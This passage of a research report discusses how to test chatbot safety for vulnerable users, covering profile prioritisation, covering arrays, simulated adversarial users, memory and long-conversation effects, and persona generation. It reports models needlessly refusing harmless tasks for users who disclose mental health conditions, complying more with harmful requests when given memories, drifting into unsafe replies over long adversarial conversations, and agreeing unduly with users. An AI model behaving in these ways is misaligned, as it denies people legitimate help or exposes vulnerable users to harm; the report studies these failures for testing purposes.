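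The manic user ranks first and the teenager last. Without *U*, the order reverses: the teenager scores 1,000,000, the user with debt 600,000 and the manic user 400,000. The teenager's profile accounts for the most expected harm, but testers already know a lot about it, so the developer should fix that problem while the testers look at manic users. Without severity, the user with debt ranks first by a wide margin. In this example, leaving out any one of the five factors changes the order.

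The severity numbers need to reflect how much worse one harm is than another. Kempermann and colleagues rate severity from 1 (negligible) to 7 (catastrophic, such as death or permanent disability). This works for them because they use thresholds to combine severity with likelihood. But multiplying by those ratings would treat a death as only seven times as bad as a negligible harm. If the three profiles had severities of 7, 6 and 3 on that scale, the user with debt would rank first by a factor of almost 17.

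If a few early tests find no failures, setting the failure rate *f* to zero would make the priority zero too, even though little testing has been done. A tester can instead use the highest rate consistent with the results.

Outside testers mostly have to guess the number of people and their exposure, so the difference between 360,000 and 300,000 is too small to matter. The rule is more useful for separating profiles whose priorities differ by a factor of ten or more.

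### Starting with known vulnerable groups

A simpler policy is to start with groups that experts already consider vulnerable. Kempermann and colleagues recommend this for high-stakes questions, partly because people who have trouble getting professional help may rely on chatbots more. These groups will often also rank high under the rule, because failures are severe for them and, judging by the experiments, more likely. Random sampling would also tend to miss the rarest groups, such as users with signs of psychosis or mania.

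One objection is that any list leaves out vulnerabilities nobody thought of. U-SafeBench's list includes gout and street racing but not debt, loneliness or being under 18. The omitted cases may also be the more dangerous ones, since In and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to be safer with well-known conditions and crimes than with obscure ones. Testers who list whatever comes to mind may therefore choose the groups that models already handle best.

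Testers can respond by reserving part of the budget for a random sample of users, drawn without regard to the list. If an unlisted group makes up 1% of users and the chatbot fails half of them, a random sample of 200 users has a 63% chance of showing at least one failure. If the group makes up only 0.1%, the chance drops to about 10%, so the sample would probably miss the problem. This method also requires a realistic source of random users, which outside testers don't have.

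A second objection is that a diagnosis leaves out other traits that can affect how safely a chatbot answers. Wang and colleagues tested three open models on 97 questions from an eating disorder forum, pairing each question with 16 short user biographies. Mentioning an eating disorder raised the safety score by 10 to 14 points out of 100. Answers to users with a low body mass index also scored higher than answers to users with a high one, by about 15 points in two models and 25 in the third. Some extra caution may be justified, because the low-weight biographies also stated a low goal weight. But people of any weight can have an eating disorder, and a tester whose only test user with anorexia is thin could wrongly conclude that the chatbot is safe for everyone with anorexia.

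The obvious solution is to write several user profiles for each diagnosis, with different bodies, ages, incomes and ways of describing themselves, and to report the worst results as well as the average. But there are soon too many combinations to test again. Experiments that cross several traits, such as SIM-VAIL, try to address this problem.

The third objection is that testing chatbots with vulnerable groups can reward overcautious models. In U-SafeBench, for example, all the harmful requests come from users with a medical condition or a criminal record, and the harmless ones come from "a healthy adult male with no criminal record". A chatbot that refused everyone in the first group and helped the healthy man would get a perfect score for both safety and helpfulness, even though it would refuse to give a pasta recipe to a person with diabetes.

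Better scoring can remove some of this reward. Wang and colleagues gave full marks to answers that engaged with the question while avoiding the risk, and left refusals out of the safety score. Refusals were only 0.04% of answers, so the large differences in safety between users came from the advice itself. Wu and colleagues also let the model ask about the user before answering. Combined with a planner that chose the questions, this raised the average score from 2.86 to 3.77, with 2.7 questions per user.

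Testers can also measure needless refusal directly with paired tests. They ask the same harmless question twice, changing only whether the user mentions the condition, and count the pairs in which the chatbot refuses only one version. Suppose that in 200 pairs, it refuses only the version that mentions the condition 24 times and only the other version 6 times. Mentioning the condition has then raised the refusal rate by 9 percentage points. If mentioning it made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 experiments.

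*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) applies this design to models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some prompts began with a short biography describing the user's job and hobbies, and some of those added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5's average task-completion score on harmless tasks was 59.5% with no biography, 50.7% with the biography and 44.6% with the added sentence. GPT-5.2's scores followed the same pattern, but GPT-5 mini's barely changed. Refusals of harmless tasks also increased.

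More than half of Opus 4.5's decline came from adding any biography at all, so a tester who compared the disclosure with a blank prompt would have attributed too much of the decline to the mental health condition. Yildirim describes the effects of disclosure as modest and not always statistically reliable, so a tester would need many pairs to measure them for a single group.

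## Experiments that cross user traits, and whether testing pairs is enough

The paired tests in the last section change one fact about the user and hold everything else fixed, so they can't show what happens when two facts change together. Two traits *interact* when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's weight advice fails 2% of users with neither an eating disorder nor diabetes, 5% of those with only an eating disorder and 4% of those with only diabetes. If the two effects added up, it would fail 7% of users with both. If it fails 30% of them instead, the interaction accounts for the other 23 percentage points.

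In a *three-way interaction*, the size of that surplus depends on a third trait. It might be 23 points for teenagers and zero for adults. Testing pairs of traits can cover the important combinations with very few test users if such cases are rare, but it will leave dangerous profiles untested if they are common.

### Crossing vulnerabilities with intents

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) crosses five user vulnerabilities with six user intents. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment. The intents are getting a belief confirmed, getting help with a risky action, seeking reassurance, becoming dependent on the chatbot, playing down symptoms and glorifying distress. The system, SIM-VAIL, ran three conversations with each of nine chatbots for each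 of the 30 pairings, for a total of 810 conversations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, with instructions to stay in character while trying to draw out unsafe replies. It stopped when it judged it had succeeded, or after ten turns. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the chatbot's behaviour in each conversation from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The researchers report their results as F statistics, which compare the differences between groups with the random variation between repeated runs. F is close to 1 when a factor has no effect. Multiplying F by its degrees of freedom (the number of independent differences behind it) gives a value proportional to the variation that the factor explains. This works here because every combination has the same number of conversations.

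| Source of variation between profiles | Degrees of freedom | F | F × degrees of freedom | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 4 | 105.72 | 423 | 46.7% |
| Intent | 5 | 26.68 | 133 | 14.7% |
| Interaction of the two | 20 | 17.42 | 348 | 38.5% |

The interaction between vulnerability and intent therefore accounts for a little under two fifths of the variation in scores between the 30 profiles. A tester who only added the average effect of each vulnerability to the average effect of each intent would miss that part.

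Simulated users with OCD, for example, had the lowest average scores of the five groups, but the scores rose when these users tried to become dependent on the chatbot or asked for help with a risky action. The average stayed low because the chatbots did well with most of the other pairings. A tester with a small budget might reasonably drop this group because of its low average, and would then miss the pairings with higher scores.

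Some of the measured interaction between vulnerability and intent may come from the scenarios. The researchers wrote one scenario for each pairing and reused it in all three repetitions. If one scenario happened to be more provocative than the rest, the high score for its pairing would look like an interaction. Testing several scenarios per pairing would show whether a high score came from the pairing or from a particular scenario.

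The ratings are also rough. For single replies, the correlation between the model judge and individual clinicians was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same reply. A second judge, GPT-5.2, largely agreed with the first about which conversations were risky (r = 0.91).

Average scores differed a lot between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, and the next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Because Claude models had also played the user and the judge, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and its average rose to 1.9. A chatbot that scores close to 1 with every user shows almost no interactions between user traits, so the two-fifths figure applies to this set of mostly 2025 models and could be very different for another set.

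Scores also rose over the course of a conversation, most steeply for mania and psychosis. To see whether the chatbot's earlier replies contributed to this rise, the researchers took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7, replaced that reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original conversations.

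The simulated users were trying to cause failures, so the University of Oxford warned in its announcement of the study that the results don't estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The experiment also tested the models through developer interfaces, without the consumer products' memory features. Intent isn't a lasting trait, so in this report's terms, SIM-VAIL crosses one part of the user profile with what happens in the conversation, rather than two traits of the same person.

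### Delusions and the course of distress

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) crossed delusional beliefs with levels of user distress. They wrote 30 personas and simulated each one with and without a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot is sentient. In both versions, the user went from no distress to mild and then moderate distress, and finally to talk of self-harm or harming others. The researchers measured how often six chatbots directed the user to professional or other support.

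At mild distress, a delusion multiplied the odds of such a response by 1.62. In the final phase, the researchers' model multiplies that effect by 0.39, giving 1.62 × 0.39 ≈ 0.63. So the delusion made the chatbots more likely to help at first and less likely to help once the user was in danger. A test with only mildly distressed users would have got the direction of the effect wrong for users in danger.

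Those odds pool results from six quite different models. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B offered help more often to users with delusions, while three smaller open models offered it less often. A delusion affected safety least in the two proprietary models, which confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies. OLMo-3-7B offered help in 37.2% of final-phase replies to users without a delusion, but in only 8.3% of those to users with one.

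Even the effect of a safety measure depended on the user. Having four open models assess the user's distress before replying reduced the odds of a reply that enabled harm to 0.36 times their earlier level. With a delusional user, the interaction multiplied this ratio by 2.69, to about 0.97, so there was almost no improvement. A developer who tested the measure only on users without delusions would have missed this.

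The researchers varied how long users stayed in each phase, and this pacing had no detectable effect on the average result. This suggests testers can leave pacing out of the grid, at least for conversations of 16 turns.

### Covering every pair with a few test users

Both experiments ran every combination of their main factors. With ten traits that is rarely practical, so software engineers use *covering arrays*. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) uses the notation CA(N; t, k, v) for a covering array with N rows and k columns, where each cell holds one of v values. For any t columns, every combination of values appears in at least one row. If rows are test users and columns are traits, such an array gives *t-way coverage*, called *pairwise coverage* when t = 2.

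This array covers four traits with three values each. There are 81 possible profiles, but nine test users are enough to include every pair of values.

| Test user | Age | Eating disorder | Mood | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 18 | None | Stable | Secure |
| 2 | Under 18 | Past | Depressed | In debt |
| 3 | Under 18 | Current | Manic | Tight |
| 4 | 18 to 64 | None | Depressed | Tight |
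| 5 | 18 to 64 | Past | Manic | Secure |
| 6 | 18 to 64 | Current | Stable | In debt |
| 7 | 65 or over | None | Manic | In debt |
| 8 | 65 or over | Past | Stable | Tight |
| 9 | 65 or over | Current | Depressed | Secure |

The array includes a depressed teenager (user 2), a teenager with a current eating disorder (user 3) and a depressed person with a current eating disorder (user 9), but no depressed teenager with a current eating disorder. If the chatbot fails only when all three traits are present, testing these nine users can't reveal the failure.

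Testing pairs of traits instead of every full profile reduces the number of test users by more as traits are added. Ten traits with three values each produce 59,049 possible profiles, but about 15 test users can cover every pair of values. There are 405 such value pairs, because the ten traits form 45 pairs and each pair has nine combinations of values. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the smallest possible number of test users is generally unknown, except when covering pairs of traits that have two values each.

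But any three of these traits have 27 combinations, and 15 users can cover at most 15 of them, so this pairwise test leaves at least 12 untested. Covering all 27 takes at least 27 users.

### The case from software faults

The argument for testing only small combinations rests on records of real software failures. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure. They examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier collections. In recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the reported flaws. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures. No failure in any of the software they reviewed needed more than six conditions.

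If no failure depends on more than six conditions, testing every combination of six is effectively as good as testing everything. For ten three-valued traits, that takes at least 3⁶ = 729 test users. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that in practice the number may be two to three times the minimum, so perhaps 2,000 users, which a laboratory could easily simulate.

Later work supports the limit of six but gives weaker support for testing only pairs. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved six variables or fewer. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite investigations in which pairwise testing could find 50% to 97% of faults.

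However, only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls included enough information to count the conditions. Failures that need many conditions are probably harder to diagnose, so they may be more common among the other 233. Also, people who could report a failure that needs ten conditions may never have seen one.

### Whether the argument transfers to chatbots

Testing with a covering array works only if a failure appears whenever the right combination is tested. This is mostly true of ordinary software, but chatbots generate replies at random. If a pair of traits makes a chatbot fail in 10% of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* conversations is 0.9ⁿ. A tester therefore needs 29 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, or 299 if the failure rate is 1%. SIM-VAIL's three repetitions were enough to compare average scores, but they would reveal a 10% failure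 only 27% of the time.

Running the 15 test users 29 times each takes 435 conversations per question. The tester can make better use of those conversations by shuffling the traits and values to build 29 different arrays, then running each array once. Every pair still appears at least 29 times, but with different traits around it. A typical combination of values for three traits would appear about 16 times, which gives an 81% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 10% of the time. With the same 15 users repeated, at least 12 of the 27 combinations would never appear.

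A more basic difference is that software faults are usually triggered by specific conditions. A microwave oven, for example, might fail only when the power is high and the timer is at 20 minutes. In a chatbot, every fact in the prompt may shift the probability of failure a little. Each of eight traits might make a failure slightly more likely, so that it becomes common only when all eight are present. In that case there is no small set of conditions to find, and the limit of six may not apply.

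User traits are also harder to separate than software settings. Depression affects sleep, work and the way a person writes, so a tester can't change it while keeping everything else the same. A language model playing a depressed user may also fill in an age or a gender that the tester never specified. A single value such as "current eating disorder" covers people with very different symptoms, but Kuhn and colleagues' method allows a tester to group values only when the system handles them all alike. A reviewer of the SIM-VAIL study wrote in the published *Peer Review File* that people with the same condition express it differently depending on gender, ethnicity and education, and that these influences combine.

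Some combinations of traits are impossible or implausible. User 2 in the table is under 18 and in debt, which is unusual because minors can rarely borrow money. Deleting that user would also remove five other pairs, including under 18 and depressed, because each pair appears only once in the array. The tester has to build a new array that avoids the implausible pair and still covers the rest.

The method is least suited to conversation histories. Kuhn and colleagues warn that it may be less effective for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. A covering array could treat each of twenty past sessions as a column, but it would guarantee only that certain pairs of sessions occur. If a chatbot becomes less careful after five consecutive conversations about dieting, an array built to cover pairs may never include that sequence.

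### What reduced test suites miss

Some researchers have applied combinatorial testing to language models, though not to user traits. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines 14 categories of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. One prompt might ask about illegal drugs in slang and cite a made-up expert. The tool can select a subset of prompts that covers every pair of options from different groups, which would take at least 84 prompts (14 × 6) instead of the full 420.

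Ugarte and colleagues ran all 420 combinations three times each. On five of the seven models, at least two of the tool's three versions drew more than twice as many unsafe replies as the same number of prompts from an older dataset. On the other two models, the best version drew 22% and 31% more. This suggests the generated prompts were more effective, but it can't show how many failures the smaller pairwise set would have missed.

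Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured that for a different problem. They gave models 1,500 questions about images and altered the image, the wording of the question, or both, for example by blurring the picture or adding typing errors. They ran all 400 combinations of image and wording changes on four models, so they could count what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

Testing one change at a time missed many failures. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes, the models answered 26% to 29% incorrectly under at least one combination of changes. These failures were easy to overlook because the models failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests. Similarly, a low failure rate per conversation can accompany a high risk per user.

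Wan and Wang also compared ways to choose 25 of the 400 combinations for each question:

| Method of choosing 25 tests | Share of affected questions found (Qwen models) |
|---|---|
| At random | 43% to 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53% to 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% to 68% |
| Combinations that had failed most often in other models | about 80% |

Pairwise arrays did better than chance but missed more than 40% of the affected questions. The best method used results from other models. If this carries over to user profiles, testers should keep the full results for older chatbots and use them to decide which profiles to try first on a new one. But blur and typing errors are very different from illness and debt, and a wrong answer about a picture isn't a safety failure, so the percentages themselves don't apply to user profiles.

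### An experiment on three-way interactions

None of these experiments measures a three-way interaction among traits of the same user. SIM-VAIL reports a three-way interaction, F(160, 540) = 1.60, but its third factor is the chatbot. It shows that the risky pairings of vulnerability and intent differ somewhat between chatbots. The effect is modest, since F times its numerator degrees of freedom is 256 and chance alone would produce about 160.

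A direct test would run all 81 combinations of the four traits in the table above. With 20 questions per profile and 30 replies to each question, each chatbot would produce 48,600 replies, far fewer than the 2.6 million responses Wan and Wang collected. Each profile should have several differently worded descriptions, so that the effect of one provocative script isn't mistaken for an interaction between traits. Clinicians should also check a sample of the ratings.

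The tester would then predict each profile's failure rate from the effects of single traits and pairs, and compare the prediction with the observed rate. With 600 replies per profile, a failure rate of 10% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points if the replies are independent, so a gap of ten points would be easy to detect. Comparing the nine-user array with the full results would show how many of the worst profiles it missed. If the predictions held for all 81 profiles on several chatbots, testers would have good reason to rely on testing pairs for these four traits. If the chatbots failed far more often than predicted with a depressed teenager who has a current eating disorder, testers would need to cover at least every combination of three traits.

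## Experiments with long histories, and summaries that stand in for them

The simulated users in the last section talked to a chatbot once, for at most 16 turns. A real user may come back for months, and anything they said in that time may still be in the model's input. Researchers have studied this by giving models memories of earlier sessions and by letting single conversations run much longer. Both kinds of test get more expensive as the history grows, so testers might use a short summary instead. The summary is an adequate substitute only if the chatbot fails as often with it as it would with the full history.

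### Harmless memories and harmful requests

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, tested whether ordinary memories make a model more likely to help with harmful requests. Their benchmark, PS-Bench, has ten users with long records of everyday conversations about work, hobbies and plans. The researchers ran these records through five memory systems, programs that store and retrieve what users say. For each of 750 harmful requests, each system retrieved three memories and passed them to the model with the request. The researchers then compared the model's replies with those it gave without memories.

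All five models complied more often when given memories, whichever system supplied them. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of requests without memories and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with them. For self-harm requests alone, its rate rose from 5% to between 11% and 17%. Across all models and systems, the relative increase ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%.

Guo and colleagues call this *intent legitimation*, meaning that a harmless memory makes a harmful request look justified. In one case, the model received memories about the user's hiking, treated a malicious request as a question about campfires, and gave detailed instructions.

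To find out which memories matter, the researchers added conversations about a single theme, such as depression or money trouble. Failures rose mainly for requests on a matching subject. Guo and colleagues conclude that failures depend on this match rather than on the amount of memory. But in another of their tests, GPT-4o-mini's failure rate rose with the number of memories, from 23.1% with none to 25.1% with one and 31.2% with ten. Both may be true, since ten memories are more likely than one to include a match.

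The researchers also wrote harmful requests to fit each user's life. One user, Deborah, had lost close family members and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. Without memories, the model Qwen3-235B complied with 15.8% of her requests and 6.6% of those for Evan, whose conversations were mostly about daily routines. With memories, the rates rose to 40.8% and 15.9%, each about two and a half times as high. The researchers take Deborah's higher rate with memories as a sign that emotionally dependent users are at greater risk. But her rate was also higher without memories, so her requests may simply have been harder to refuse.

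### Memories that leak into other tasks

PersistBench, the benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, covers failures that can occur when the user asks for nothing harmful. In 200 cases, the model should ignore memories from an unrelated part of the user's life. In another 200, the user asks a neutral question, and the model should not slant its answer towards a belief or identity in the stored memories. The median failure rate of 18 models was 53% on the first set and almost 98% on the second. GPT-5.2 did best, at 4% and 59%.

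These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for cases that cause failures and counted a case as failed if any of three replies failed. If 53% of cases fail by that rule, the failure rate for a single reply is between 22% and 53%. It is 22% if all cases are equally risky, and 53% if some cases always fail and the rest never do.

When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, leakage failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. So these failures, like those in PS-Bench, depend on a particular memory being paired with a particular question. If a summary leaves out that memory, the test could miss the failure.

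Pulipaka and colleagues also tried giving the model only the memories most similar to the question. The strictest filter cut leakage from 50% to zero and undue agreement from 88% to 14%. But the model then failed to make full use of relevant memories in 97% of cases that called for them, up from 20%. A filter like this could withhold a user's disclosure of anorexia when they ask about losing weight.

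### How far exhaustive testing can go

Most of these memory tests end with a single question, but Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed whole conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. A language model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, either specialized medical advice or information about building a weapon. Another copy of the same model played the assistant, and a safety classifier labelled every reply.

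After a fixed opening message, the assistant wrote two replies, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each, and so on. At a depth of 11 messages, six from the assistant and five from the user, this gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 conversations. Each further exchange multiplies that number by four, and Salmani and Lewis considered 11 the greatest practical depth. A depth of 101 would give about 2.5 × 10³⁰ conversations, so they sampled 2,500 for each model and goal.

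Across three open models, the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. Testing every branch to depth 11 would therefore have missed a large part of the decline.

Even the short trees were exhaustive only over the two replies randomly sampled at each point, out of the countless replies the model could have written. The 2,048 conversations also overlap, since half of them begin with the same first reply. With ten trees for each model and goal, each first-reply rate is based on only 20 replies. Even if all 20 are safe, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. A set of 2,048 separate conversations would usually give a better estimate of a rate than one complete tree.

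Later in the long conversations, the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, yet the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the assistant's earlier concessions made further ones more likely. But a user can still pursue a harmful goal through innocent-looking follow-ups, and Salmani and Lewis did not test the same messages without the earlier conversation. Their simulated user was also far more persistent than most real ones, although it did not search different branches of the conversation for the one most likely to produce a harmful reply, as automated attacks do.

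### What a summary has to preserve

Suppose a tester replaces each history *h* with a summary *s(h)*. The summary is *adequate* if, for the same user, question and product version, the chatbot is equally likely to fail with either:

P(failure | h) = P(failure | s(h))

To find out which users are at risk, a tester needs each summary to be an adequate substitute for the full history. For an overall failure rate, it is enough if the errors from using summaries cancel out on average. Whether a summary is adequate also depends on the question. "Has had anorexia" might be enough for a question about weight, but it would be useless for a question about debt.

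The experiments suggest several things that a summary should keep:

| Item | Example | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Dieting came up in four of six sessions | Guo and colleagues found more failures when memories matched the request |
| Disclosed risks | The user mentioned anorexia | Models gave safer answers when they knew about a user's mental health |
| Mood trend | Calm at first, now hopeless | Aquilina and colleagues found that a delusion had opposite effects at mild distress and in a crisis |
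| Earlier concessions by the model | It refused to set a calorie limit, then gave one | Salmani and Lewis saw safety decline even as the user's messages became milder |
| Attachment | The user calls the chatbot their only friend | Plausible, but Deborah's case is weak evidence |

Even a summary with all five items loses the order, wording and repetition of the original. "Has had periods of recovery and relapse" describes both someone who is well today and someone who is ill. A user who writes "I was good today" may mean that they ate nothing, but a summary may record only that they had a good day. "Asked about fasting" can stand for one question or fifty.

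Gradual change is especially easy to miss in a summary. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that each reply may look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows a user sliding into psychosis. A summary assembled from separate notes on each session could miss this change for the same reason.

### Whether summaries understate or overstate the risk

PS-Bench gives a reason to expect summaries to understate the risk. Guo and colleagues report that safety suffered least with Mem0, a system that stores abstract memories, and more with systems that store detailed episodes. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 had a failure rate of 21.4% with Mem0 and 28.6% with the more detailed A-Mem. A tester's summary resembles an abstract memory, so if the real chatbot sees the details, the test may make it look safer than it is.

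This pattern held for four of the five models, but with GPT-4o the detailed A-Mem had the lowest failure rate. The systems also differ in ways other than level of detail, and none of them gave the model the full history. GPT-4o-mini's failure rate also rose from 28.7% to 35.4% when a short user profile was added to the memories from one system.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared full histories with extracted memories and found an error in the opposite direction. The researchers generated short conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked a multiple-choice question on the subject. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without history switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% of the time with memories extracted by Mem0. On science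 questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

The notes tended to keep the user's belief and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the results on moral questions were almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or disagreed (42.1%), but the rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction. A prose summary of roughly the same length that covered both speakers reduced the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, so brevity was not the main problem.

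The instructions around the text also affected the model's answers. In a separate comparison, the model received the full conversation each time. It adopted the user's wrong answer to 21.4% of the moral questions when the prompt presented the conversation as stored memories, and to 12.6% with minimal instructions. A tester who changes both the text and the instructions can't tell which change affected the result.

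Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 students, then gave five models either the full history or a memory profile summarizing it. The models commented on personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. With the profile, the share of replies that found no fault with the user rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4. With the full history, it rose by only 12 and 2 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may account for part of the gap.

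Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern. Its rate rose by 25 points with the full history but did not change significantly with the profile. It also rose by 15 points when the researchers supplied unrelated conversations of similar length, so length alone, which a summary removes, may explain much of the effect. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the history or the profile.

These figures measure undue agreement rather than harm, so they can't be used to estimate how far a summary would distort a safety test. But they show that the error can go either way, depending on the model and on how the summary is written. Adding a fixed safety margin to every result would therefore not correct it.

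### Products that store only a summary

All this applies to summaries that replace something the real model would see. But according to Pulipaka and colleagues, many products use the simple design described earlier, in which the model sees only stored memories of past sessions. Testing these products with full transcripts would be unrealistic. If a company used Mem0 with GPT-5.2, the 41.2% figure would describe its product's behaviour on those moral questions, and the 5.7% figure would be misleading.

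The summary must come from the product, however, because a tester who writes one by hand may include a correction that the product would have dropped. The most realistic test is to have the earlier conversations in a real account, let the product build its own memory, and then ask the question. PersistBench's cases start from finished memories, so it can't detect errors in how a product writes them.

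A tester who summarizes the current conversation, by contrast, is replacing text that the model would usually see in full.

### Correcting the estimate with full replays

When a summary replaces a longer text, testers can measure the error on a random subsample and correct for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester draws 10,000 histories from the reference population, in proportion to how often they occur, and runs one test with a summary of each. The chatbot fails 400 times, or 4.0%. The tester then picks 1,000 of these histories at random and repeats the test with the full text:

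| | Fails with full history | Passes with full history |
|---|---|---|
| Fails with summary | 35 | 5 |
| Passes with summary | 25 | 935 |

In this subsample, the chatbot fails 40 times with the summaries and 60 times with the full histories. The average difference is 20 in 1,000, or 2.0 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4.0% + 2.0% = 6.0%.

As in the paired tests of needless refusal, chance is unlikely to explain the 25-to-5 split. If the summaries were adequate, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one in 3,000 experiments.

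The correction adds its own uncertainty to the result. The standard error of the 4.0% is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 10,000), or about 0.20 percentage points. In the correction, each pair counts as +1 if only the full history produces a failure, −1 if only the summary does, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these values is 30/1,000 − 0.02² = 0.0296, so the standard error of their average is √(0.0296 / 1,000), or about 0.54 points. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore √(0.20² + 0.54²) ≈ 0.58 points, ignoring a small effect from the overlap between the samples.

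The 95% interval for the corrected rate is therefore about 4.9% to 7.1%. Without the correction, the tester would have reported 3.6% to 4.4%, a narrower interval that doesn't overlap the corrected one. Running more summarized tests would have narrowed the uncorrected interval further around the wrong value.

Without the summaries, the 1,000 replays give an estimate of 6.0% with a standard error of 0.75 points. The tester would need about 700 more replays to reduce that error to 0.58. The 10,000 summarized tests are therefore worth running only if a replay costs more than about 14 times as much as a summarized test. That is possible for long histories. The students' histories in the study by Jain and colleagues averaged about 34,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly 70 times the length of a 500-token summary. If the results from summaries and full histories differed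 more often, the summarized tests would save fewer replays.

An average correction can hide large errors for particular users. If summaries understate the risk by 10 points for one user in five and overstate it by 2.5 points for everyone else, the average difference is zero. Testers can calculate a separate correction for each group if they have enough replays in each.

The method also works poorly for rare failures. Suppose the tester wants to show that fewer than one history in 10,000 leads to a failure, and the 1,000 replays show no disagreements. The estimated correction is then zero. But if summaries missed failures in 0.3% of histories, 1,000 replays would still show no disagreements about 5% of the time. The replays therefore can't rule out an error 30 times as large as the one-in-10,000 limit.

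Finally, a replayed history may contain replies that the chatbot under test would not have given. Jain and colleagues recorded their histories with GPT-4.1 Mini and then gave them to other models, so Claude received GPT-4.1 Mini's replies as its own side of the conversation. If those replies include a concession that Claude would never have made, the replay may overstate Claude's failure rate. Claude could write new replies instead, but the user's recorded messages might then no longer fit. A simulated user could answer the new replies, but its messages may differ from what the real user would have written.

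## Generated personas and measures of coverage

People wrote many of the test users described so far. For example, professionals invented the clients used by Kempermann and colleagues, and the experiment included only 72 of them. Writing thousands this way would take too long, so testers usually use a language model to generate *personas*, written descriptions of invented people. They then need to check that the personas don't describe the same few people over and over.

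### Three ways to generate test users

The simplest method is free prompting, in which the tester asks a model for, say, 100 varied people who might want to lose weight. The results tend to be typical people, because a language model favours text that is likely given its training data. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, report that the personas cluster around stereotypes even when the prompt asks for diversity, and attribute this partly to developers tuning models on human feedback.

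Suppose that a model asked for a persona with anorexia describes a thin young woman 95% of the time. If it writes twenty personas independently, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all of them will be thin young women. This matters because Wang and colleagues found that models gave safer answers to thin users than to heavier ones.

A tester can instead draw traits such as age, job and region from census-like tables and have the model write a biography around them. Nemotron Personas, a dataset of 100,000 personas, follows US demographic statistics in this way. The tables control how often each listed trait occurs. But census data doesn't cover eating disorders, so if a biography mentions one, the model added it, and the detail may again be a typical one.

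The third method expands a short description. Concordia, a software library for simulating people, generates memories from childhood onward to explain how the persona behaves today. This makes each persona longer, but not necessarily more different from the others.

### Evolving a program that writes personas

Paglieri and colleagues don't try to improve the personas directly. They have a language model improve the program that writes them, in five steps:

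1. A model turns a short description of a setting, such as users of food delivery apps in London, into a questionnaire. It picks two or three axes on which people might differ, such as budget, and writes questions with five-point answers for each.
2. The program writes 25 personas for that setting. It first decides roughly where each person falls on every axis, then expands each outline into a full description.
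3. A model plays each persona and answers the questionnaire. The researchers reset its memory after every question so that one answer can't influence the next. The average answer on each axis gives the persona's position, so the population becomes 25 points in a space of two or three dimensions.
4. Six metrics score how well these points fill the space.
5. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite code, changes the program and keeps the versions that score best. Some of its instructions ask for people at the extremes of each axis, and others for people with internal contradictions.

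The researchers repeated this for 500 rounds, which took about three days and 25 million calls to a small model. The finished program takes little compute to run and works for new settings.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the space within a fixed distance of some persona |
| Convex hull volume | Size of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points |
| Average distance | How far apart two personas are on average |
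| Minimum distance | How far apart the two most similar personas are |
| Dispersion | Radius of the largest empty region |
| KL divergence | How far the points depart from an even spread (zero means no difference) |

Using several metrics prevents a set of personas from scoring well too easily. For example, a few extreme personas at the corners would give a large hull but leave the middle empty.

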